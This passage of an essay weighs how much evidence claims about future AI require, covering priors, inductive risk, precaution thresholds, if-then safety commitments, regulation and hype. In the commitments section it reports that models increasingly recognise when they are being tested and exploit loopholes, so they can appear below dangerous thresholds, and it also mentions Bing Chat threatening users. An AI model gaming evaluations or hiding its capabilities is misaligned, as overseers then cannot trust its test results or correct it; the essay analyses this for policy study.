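This argument applies only partly to claims about what AI will be able to do. The problem of tiny probabilities mostly disappears, because forecasters usually give such claims probabilities between 10% and 90%. Forecasters can also build track records more easily, because new models come out every few months and a forecast of next year's test scores can be checked next year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on later ones.

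Only some capability claims have reference classes. Someone predicting the next doubling of time horizons can draw on more than a dozen earlier doublings, while the precedents for transformative AI are the industrial revolution and perhaps the invention of farming. The complaint about theory applies fully to both predictions, since forecasters can't use scaling laws to determine which abilities a model will have. Erdil estimates when AI will match people by starting from the amount of computation evolution used, which is close to the kind of reasoning Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

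Of the arguments for demanding demonstrated results, the one about burden of proof applies least to predictions of what AI will be able to do. It comes from political philosophy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so those who call for restrictions must defend their numbers. That reasoning doesn't extend to simply believing that an AI will do a month's programming in 2028, because the belief restricts nobody.

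One weakness of capability forecasts is that the questions people can score are often not the ones they care about. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant very little, because Metaculus defined parity by results in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

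### Invented inputs and borrowed evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), makes two criticisms of forecasts that human-level AI is imminent.

The first is about models. In the author's city, politicians who want a new railway make a spreadsheet in which it pays for itself, and their opponents make another in which it doesn't. Each side gets the answer it wants by adjusting guesses, such as how many drivers will switch to the train. The author thinks the models behind *AI 2027* have the same fault, though without the bad faith, because their results are based on made-up numbers and so are made up too.

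It is true that a model adds no evidence beyond its inputs. Anyone who has already taken account of Kokotajlo's guess that AI doubles coding speed should not become more confident again because a model containing that guess gives 2028. But a model can still show which guesses matter. In the AI Futures Project's calculation, today's uplift affected the result far more than the uplift required of an Automated Coder, so researchers can see what to measure next. A railway spreadsheet that shows its assumptions clearly is useful to the council for the same reason.

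The second charge is that people present evidence for one thing as evidence for another. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which the author summarizes as going from "smart high-schooler" performance on some tasks to PhD-level performance on all of them. Another is using METR's software tasks to predict general progress. The author calls these results "in no way evidence" for progress in other fields or even in real programming. That is too strong, because rising scores on programming tests are more likely if AI is on course to do a programmer's job than if it isn't, which is enough to make them evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the tests resemble the job, which critics of METR's work dispute.

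Commenters on the post questioned its standard of evidence. One noted that the author demanded academic consensus from *AI 2027* but cited two blog posts against it. Another agreed that people who expect human-level AI soon have often overrated their methods, but asked what neutral test their evidence was failing. This commenter argued that the test couldn't be peer review, because many peer-reviewed results have failed to replicate, or realism, because medical researchers learn from mice. The author answered that a study earns trust when it survives criticism and other researchers reproduce it, and that nobody had reproduced METR's.

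That is a reasonable standard, and METR's work only partly meets it. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both reanalysed METR's results, but a replication would need new tasks and timings from new people. The standard has to apply to everyone. No replicated study shows that AI will still be unable to run a research project in 2030, or that economies will absorb it slowly. A sceptic can reasonably say there isn't enough evidence to believe a claim about future AI, but saying "so it won't happen" is a forecast that needs the same kind of support as anyone else's.

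### Scepticism at the end of 2026

Few sceptics who follow the field closely now deny that AI is improving fast. The philosopher Dan Williams calls their current position "responsible AI scepticism". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) contrasts it with three predictions: that AI will take over most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at nearly every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after. Williams accepts the direction of each prediction, as distinct from its speed and scale. He cites METR's doubling times and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with its model Claude the same month, and rejects the idea that today's systems are "fancy auto-complete".

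Williams argues that AI might speed up AI research more gradually than forecasters expect, that the resulting systems might be brilliant at some things and poor at others, and that society might take decades to change. But Williams concedes that no sceptical argument is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens after a capability exists. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so somebody has to find out whether testing can safely be made faster. They set a lower bar for "transformative" than the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as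 Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had applied the word to electricity and the internet, which it also called "normal". People who agree that AI is transformative may therefore still expect very different things.

Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that we "have no idea how to create" superintelligent machines. Newport thinks they are many technical innovations away, if they are possible at all, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations. Newport regards this as an idea from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical questions.

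Newport is right that nobody has published a design for a superintelligence, but in AI, not knowing how to do something has been a poor guide to whether it will happen. In 2016 nobody knew how to write a program that could answer questions on any subject. Developers later produced that ability by training larger networks instead of programming it directly. The lack of a design is therefore better evidence against a particular date for superintelligence than against its ever being built. Newport's flat statement that OpenAI and Anthropic are "not able" to build superintelligence is also a claim about capabilities, and no one has demonstrated it.

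### How extraordinary is the claim?

Williams and *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* both appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 99, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% takes 999.

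Evidence for a claim can build up from several modest observations. Suppose a claim starts at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and an observation is five times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 5 to 99, or about 4.8%. A second, equally strong observation multiplies the odds by five again only if it is independent of the first, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning of one observation doesn't help you predict the other. If the two overlap, the second might multiply the odds by only 1.5, and if it is the same finding reported in another newspaper, it leaves the odds unchanged.

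| Reports of evidence | All independent | Overlapping | One finding repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 86% | 15% | 4.8% |

Most of the evidence about AI overlaps, in that different measurements can share the same fault. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both come from tasks with clear right answers, so if such tasks are easier for AI than real jobs, both will be too high. Company revenue doesn't have this fault, because customers pay for work they find useful. They may, however, be paying for tools that never do a whole job. A sceptic would therefore learn more from one good measurement of a new kind than from ten more benchmarks like these.

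The harder question is how low the prior should be. Williams starts from the claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history would have to happen within a few years. How rare such changes are depends on what one counts. One industrial revolution in the last 300 years gives a 1% chance for any three-year period. Counting farming as well, and going back 12,000 years, gives two transformations and a chance of 0.05%. After four independent pieces of evidence like those in the table, someone who started at 1% would be at 86%, and someone who started at 0.05% would be at 24%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to sceptics. If there is no proper reference class for advanced AI, they can't use one to show that the prior is tiny.

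The prior also depends on the claim. It is an ordinary claim that time horizons will double again, since they have already doubled about 16 times. It is a much bolder claim that all three of Williams's predictions will come true, because each depends on the one before. Someone who gives each prediction a 60% chance, assuming the previous one comes true, should give all three together only a 22% chance. But doubts about the third prediction are no reason to doubt the first.

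Low priors can also be wrong. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. One miss doesn't discredit a method, but confident predictions that AI would not do something have failed often enough that a lack of precedent can't settle whether it will.

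### Demonstrations short of the real thing

A sceptic who accepts only the finished system as evidence will never accept a forecast of it. Demanding a demonstration is more useful when the sceptic names an earlier result that should appear if the forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2024 that researchers measure how people do their jobs with and without AI, which would teach them more about work than an exam score does.

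Kapoor and colleagues have since begun such tests for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. Most evaluations of it use tasks that a computer can score, where models have improved rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, so they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and had experts review the papers. The reviewers clearly rejected them. This result counts against the view that AI could already do this work by itself, but it is weak evidence about 2028, because one round of results can't show how fast AI is improving. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

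The repeats will be more useful if both sides state their predictions beforehand. Forecasters who expect AI to automate research within two years should expect reviewers to start accepting AI-written papers well before then, and another two years of rejections would count heavily against their forecast. Acceptances would be evidence against the chasm, but they would matter much less to Kapoor and colleagues' other main thesis, because an AI that writes good papers doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

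## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Some people argue that the evidence we should demand depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Kapoor and colleagues can wait to see how the next models do on their test with little harm, but waiting for proof could do a great deal of harm when a company is deciding whether to release a model that might help somebody build a weapon. People who argue this can agree with sceptics that the evidence about future AI is weak and still want to act on it.

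### Which mistake is worse

The argument comes from the philosophy of science. No evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

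Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Some argue that scientists don't have to accept or reject one, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. His reply isn't very convincing, because the scientist can also be unsure about the 5% and say so.

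Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they report a result. For example, a 1978 Dow Chemical study tested whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven of them used new standards meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote. Pathologists who treat every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while treating every such growth as cancer may lead to needlessly strict regulation. People who see only the final count can't correct for how the pathologists classified these growths.

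People who test AI make similar choices. When METR's staff review a suspicious run, they must decide whether the model did the task or exploited the scoring. A reviewer who worries about missing a dangerous ability will count doubtful successes that a reviewer who worries about exaggerating AI's abilities will reject.

Inductive risk does not make a frightening claim more likely to be true. Douglas accepts that, given a set of background assumptions, values have no role in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and argued that scientists only have to decide what to believe, and that value judgements are needed only for decisions about how to act. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Levi's distinction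 is useful for claims about AI, because someone can give a dangerous capability only a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and still think that governments should prepare for it.

### When a precaution pays

The simplest rule for such decisions compares two quantities:

act if probability of the loss × loss avoided > cost of acting

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a possible loss of 100. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1%, because 1% of 100 is 1. At 5%, spending 1 saves 5 on average, even though the loss would probably never have happened. If the precaution works only half the time, it saves half as much on average, and the threshold doubles to 2%.

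People can disagree about a probability and still agree on what to do. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups should want a precaution that is worth taking when the chance is above 0.1%, though they should disagree about one with a threshold of 1%. But their agreement is reassuring only if both estimates are roughly right, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such a probability reliably.

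It may also be possible to wait for better evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and research will settle the question within a year. Someone who waits will pay for the precaution only if the danger is real, but a real danger might strike before the year is over. If *q* is the chance that it does, the average cost of waiting is

5% × (*q* × 100 + (1 − *q*) × 1)

Acting now means a loss of 1, so waiting has the lower expected loss as long as *q* is below 19%. That limit falls quickly as the danger becomes more likely.

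| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if a real danger's chance of striking within the year is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |

Research rarely settles a question completely, and waiting for more of it makes sense only if some possible result would change what we do. Suppose a study would detect a real danger only half the time and would never raise a false alarm. If it found nothing, the probability of danger would fall from 5% to 2.6%, which is still above the 1% threshold. The precaution would be worth taking whatever the study found, so there would be no reason to wait for the study. It would have to detect about 81% of real dangers before a reassuring result could change the decision.

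### No fire alarm

People who plan to wait for decisive evidence also have to recognise it when it comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they won't. He was answering people who thought it was too early to work on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with those dangers.

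The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five out of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

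Yudkowsky expected AI progress to produce signs of danger, but never a clear signal that it was time to act. Whenever an AI did something impressive, people could say that the task was easier than it had looked. Sometimes they would be right, as they were about chess after Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to give a clear warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky accepted that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His argument still holds if experts are as likely to say "decades away" when a technology is two years away as when it is decades away, because the statement then has a likelihood ratio of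 1 and should not reassure anyone.

Yudkowsky tested this kind of confidence at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, one suggesting a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find the two-year question easy.

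MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or wait for one, and that those who wait will at best act when it is "too late to help much". He was right that the signs would remain open to argument, since forecasters and sceptics still draw different conclusions from the same results in late 2026. But embarrassment can't explain as much of the disagreement as it might have in 2017, now that OpenAI has publicly set a date for an automated AI researcher. Many sceptics have looked at the evidence and sincerely interpret it differently.

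### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden jump in AI's abilities could make it too late to reduce the risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 96 experts contributed to it.

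Something like this happened to the report itself between 5 December 2024, when the contributors finished writing, and its publication in January. OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One was a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the contributors wrote the risk assessments.

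In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the drawback of acting early differently, warning that governments may entrench measures that don't work. This matters for the decision rule because a bad law may stay in force long after people know it is bad. If a precaution costs 1 a year and nobody can repeal it for ten years, it has to prevent ten times as much loss to be worthwhile, which raises the threshold in the example from 1% to 10%. A law that expires unless legislators renew it can therefore be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent one.

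Several AI companies made this kind of decision in 2025. They added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. As with Rudner's drug, the companies treated missing a real danger as a worse mistake than adding safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Policies that produce evidence

Both sides of the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" want evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do before they have it. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for.

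The evidence is incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

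Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more research and why. But people remember tobacco and climate change as examples because those warnings were right, so the history can't show that the dangers of AI are real.

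The most useful part of the paper is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they do it, like a rule about nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures, such as registering the most advanced systems with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one as of February 2025.

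The earlier example shows why such measures can be worthwhile. Suppose again that a danger has a 5% chance of being real and, if real, a 5% chance of striking within the year. Suppose also that a reporting rule costs 0.1 and will produce decisive evidence by the end of the year. The average cost of introducing the rule and waiting is then 0.4, compared with 1 for taking the full precaution now and 5 for doing nothing. This assumes that the reports will contain what the government needs to know. Casper and colleagues also say that the downside of asking developers to register is "practically negligible". That seems fair, but 15 measures together could be a real burden, especially for a small company that has to pay for outside assessments.

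The two sides are closer on these measures than the argument makes them seem. Bommasani and most of the same co-authors have since urged governments to encourage testing before release, to make companies disclose more, to track harms after release, and to protect outside researchers who look for flaws in AI models. Casper and colleagues' list includes a similar measure for each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, also supports requiring "evidence-generating reporting" from the leading developers.

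They still disagree about restrictions on what companies may build or release. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to look at marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 3% without AI and 3.5% with it. An AI restriction removes only the extra half a percentage point. If an attack would cost 100 times as much as the restriction, the restriction saves on average only half of what it costs. Stricter controls on companies that sell biological materials could reduce the whole 3.5%, so they might be worth paying for even when the AI restriction isn't. But as Casper and colleagues note, forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. If a government insists on measuring marginal risk before it acts, newer models may be in use by the time it has an accurate figure.

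### False alarms and tiny probabilities

Someone who acts whenever the probability of a danger is above 1% has to expect many false alarms. At exactly 1%, the danger does not appear in 99 cases out of 100.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known example in AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam on a large scale. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and making research harder.

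The lack of harm is only weak evidence that the decision was wrong, because harm was unlikely even if the caution was sensible. The nine-month delay also did fairly little damage. The episode is more worrying for two other reasons. Two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model in August, so a precaution taken by one company may not work for long. And people who remember a false alarm may ignore the next warning. If the lost credibility does as much damage as the precaution itself, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%.

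The decision rule also has the strange consequence that anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion has an average cost of 1,000, so the rule would justify spending up to 1,000 to prevent it.

One answer is that a precaution can also cause a disaster. Slowing down AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying an invention that would have saved a trillion. The decision then depends on which tiny probability is larger, which nobody knows. The same problem arises with ordinary probabilities. If a precaution has a 3% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and a 2.5% chance of causing one, it saves only 0.5 on average, which isn't enough to justify a cost of 1. So the rule is useful only when there is some evidence that a precaution is more likely to prevent the loss than to cause it.

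The objection also doesn't apply to many people who call for action on AI, because they think the chance of disaster is at least a few per cent. A critic can reasonably say that their estimates are too high, but if the estimates are right, the case for acting doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

### Commitments with a trigger

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, people could choose some AI result as their alarm and agree in advance how to respond. AI companies have since tried something similar with "if-then" commitments, in which a company says what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, it might promise to restrict access to any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated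 such documents in 2025.

This is an attractive compromise because people can agree on the response without agreeing on when, or whether, they will need it. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach the threshold expects the commitment to require very little, while someone who thinks one will next year gets a plan that is ready in time.

A company has to detect that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability early enough to put safeguards in place. Suppose it tests its models every three months and needs six months to prepare safeguards once a model passes a trigger level. A model could pass that level just after a test, so the safeguards might not be ready until nine months later. Time horizons have recently doubled every four months or faster. If the dangerous ability doubles every four months, it will grow almost fivefold in nine months, so the company would have to set the trigger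 at about a fifth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger could be set at about two-fifths.

The test also has to be accurate at the level of the trigger. METR's tests in the spring of 2026 could not have shown whether a model had reached a 40-hour trigger, because the interval around the 12-hour estimate that Cotra reported extended well beyond 40 hours.

Companies and governments therefore need to decide beforehand what to do if a test is inconclusive. Bengio describes some frameworks that require safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and others that require developers to show evidence of safety before they release a model. After an inconclusive test, developers could release the model under the first kind of framework but not the second. Choosing between these frameworks means deciding which mistake is worse, as Rudner argued.

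Testing has also become harder. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so a model could appear to be below a threshold it has already passed. They also warn that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) finds nothing. The team may have had too little time or access.

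Finally, somebody has to check that companies keep their commitments. Outsiders have no established way to confirm a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they may find it hard even to tell whether a company such as Anthropic has crossed its own warning threshold. Most of the commitments are voluntary, so a company that reaches a threshold can change it instead of following its plan. A few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law, which would at least make it harder to change a threshold in this way.

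## The case for asking who benefits

AI companies write their own safety commitments and make many of the predictions and warnings those commitments respond to. Some critics therefore start by asking what people gain when others believe their claims. They can ask this without assuming that anyone is lying. Their best argument is about how predictions spread and why some attract billions of dollars.

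### Promises that raise money

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology affect what people do before the technology works. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that many ventures in science and technology depend on such promises for momentum. This is especially true before a product reaches the market, when it needs continued investment but nobody has yet shown that it is useful. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) describes how a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

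Anthropic went public in November 2026. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. That valuation depends heavily on what buyers expect AI to do. Such investment pays for computing power, which improves models, so a forecast of rapid progress can help bring that progress about. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

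A promise can therefore come true even if the person who made it had no good reason to expect that. Hype can also make a claim about future AI more likely to be true. But money can't guarantee success, as US agencies discovered when they paid for machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that vague promises about the distant future are especially good at keeping investors interested. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment within a few years, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at no definite date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. The term fits talk of a coming age of abundance better than OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which has a deadline. However, OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its earlier goal of a research intern, and a company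 that assesses its own results is also somewhat harder to prove wrong.

Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both writers deny being prophets but make sweeping predictions. They present advanced AI as the next step in history, fit its risks into an optimistic story, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Barkett argues that competitors would normally try to sound different, so the similarity probably reflects the position their companies share. Two essays are a small sample, though, and people without an AI company to promote have written similarly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the merging of human and machine intelligence our "destiny" in 2001, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

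Interests can distort what the public hears even if everyone is sincere. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split on whether AI will transform society by 2030. Suppose also that investors, journalists and conference organisers give a platform to nine in ten of those who say yes and one in ten of those who say no. The public hears 45 people say yes and five say no, so an even split looks like 90% agreement.

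Something similar may have happened in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited AI developers' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini point out that he presented the statement as the shared view of experts, although experts were deeply divided.

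### Alarm as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the idea as critics exaggerating a technology to make its dangers seem larger. The critic accepts the seller's account of what the product can do and presents those abilities as a threat.

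*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to "emotion AI", software that its makers say can detect people's feelings. A campaign against the software that stresses its power would support the makers' claim that it works. Employers might then be more likely to use it on job applicants, who could be rejected because of meaningless scores.

Vice later interviewed Vinsel for an episode that applied the term to predictions that AI will kill us all. The technology critic Paris Marx similarly calls such predictions a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more capable and distracts from more ordinary harms.

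The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed this argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call people who promise that AI will bring paradise "boosters" and people who fear that it will end humanity "doomers". According to Scroll.in's review, they consider the two groups alike because both treat AI as enormously powerful and distract people from its effects on jobs, discrimination and the environment. Companies can benefit from the belief that AI is powerful even when their products are poor. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Bender and Hanna point out that "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote drivers, and that AI's shortcomings haven't stopped companies from using it to undermine workers.

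In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna write that people worried about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, but that instead there is a "mad dash" to build larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of a company that expresses that worry while building such models, but not of campaigners such as PauseAI, who want the building to stop.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses on political power. His *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) calls the warnings of people like Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by making a hypothetical catastrophe the centre of debate, they present themselves as the reluctant guardians of a dangerous technology, a role that requires huge investment and leaves the important decisions to them. Meanwhile, software already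 controls how Amazon's warehouse workers move. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models. This is good evidence that officials listened to warnings about future systems, but it is harder to establish whether warehouse workers would otherwise have had more protection.

The charge of criti-hype works only if the seller's claim is exaggerated. If emotion AI could read feelings reliably, a warning about it would be accurate. So critics must show that a technology falls short before dismissing warnings about it as hype, and their evidence can go out of date. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, objects that the book describes the AI of 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit to not using the technology. Since the book went to press in late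 2024, AI agents have gone from completing tasks that take people less than an hour to completing tasks that take about a week. This progress weakens the book's claims about what AI can do much more than its claims about who profits from exaggerating it.

### Old prophecies in new surveys

Fisher and Severini trace today's forecasts to much older ideas. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal mining that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared that a "singularity", a point at which machines would transform human life beyond recognition, was inevitable. Kurzweil later argued that each technology levels off but is followed by one that improves faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expected the singularity in the mid-2040s.

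In *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about the dangers of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments. He relied on surveys of experts instead, and concluded that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had absorbed the older ideas. In one survey, only 31% of the people invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. If these respondents had absorbed the older ideas, the survey made Kurzweil's assumptions look like independent scientific opinion.

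This is a good reason to check how surveyors choose their respondents, but Fisher and Severini infer the influence rather than measure it. Their criticism also applies less to forecasts based on test results, because a model's score doesn't depend on what its testers have read. Forecasters could still inherit the assumption that scores will keep rising. Sceptics have inherited assumptions too. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, expected trends to follow S-curves and predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

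Fisher and Severini say they are not trying to discredit people who expect AI to transform society. An idea with a strange history can still be right, and many claims about AI don't depend on a theory of history. For example, anyone can check in 2028 whether an AI does a month of a programmer's work.

### Rules that shut out competitors

Some critics also accuse companies of warning about AI to get rules that keep competitors out. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some company leaders stood to make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. In an October 2025 post on X, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

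Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones, because many of the costs of following a rule are the same for any company. If a safety assessment costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $10 million pays 50%. But governments can write rules that avoid this. The strictest duties in Biden's order applied only above a certain amount of computing power, which few start-ups could afford.

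Companies can also benefit from a law that replaces stricter ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), the AI safety writer Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

O'Sullivan thinks warnings help companies avoid regulation, while Andreessen thinks they help companies get it. Each could be right about a different company or a different rule. But a critic who treats lobbying for rules and lobbying against them as equally good signs of self-interest can't use either as evidence. The critic would learn more from looking at who would be burdened by a particular rule and what the company would have faced without it.

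Asking for regulation can also go badly for a company. Masnick (2026), a technology blogger who accuses Anthropic of wanting a "regulatory moat", reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, days after Amodei published a plan for regulating AI. Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign, so it had to shut off access for everyone. The episode makes it harder to see warnings as an easy route to profit, though it doesn't rule out a selfish motive.

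### Interests on the other side

People who dismiss the dangers of AI, or its abilities, have interests as well.

| Who | What they could gain or lose | What it helps them if others believe |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies raising money | Investment, staff and customers | AI will soon be very capable, and this company can manage the risks |
| AI companies facing new rules | Costs and delays | The risks are speculative or already under control |
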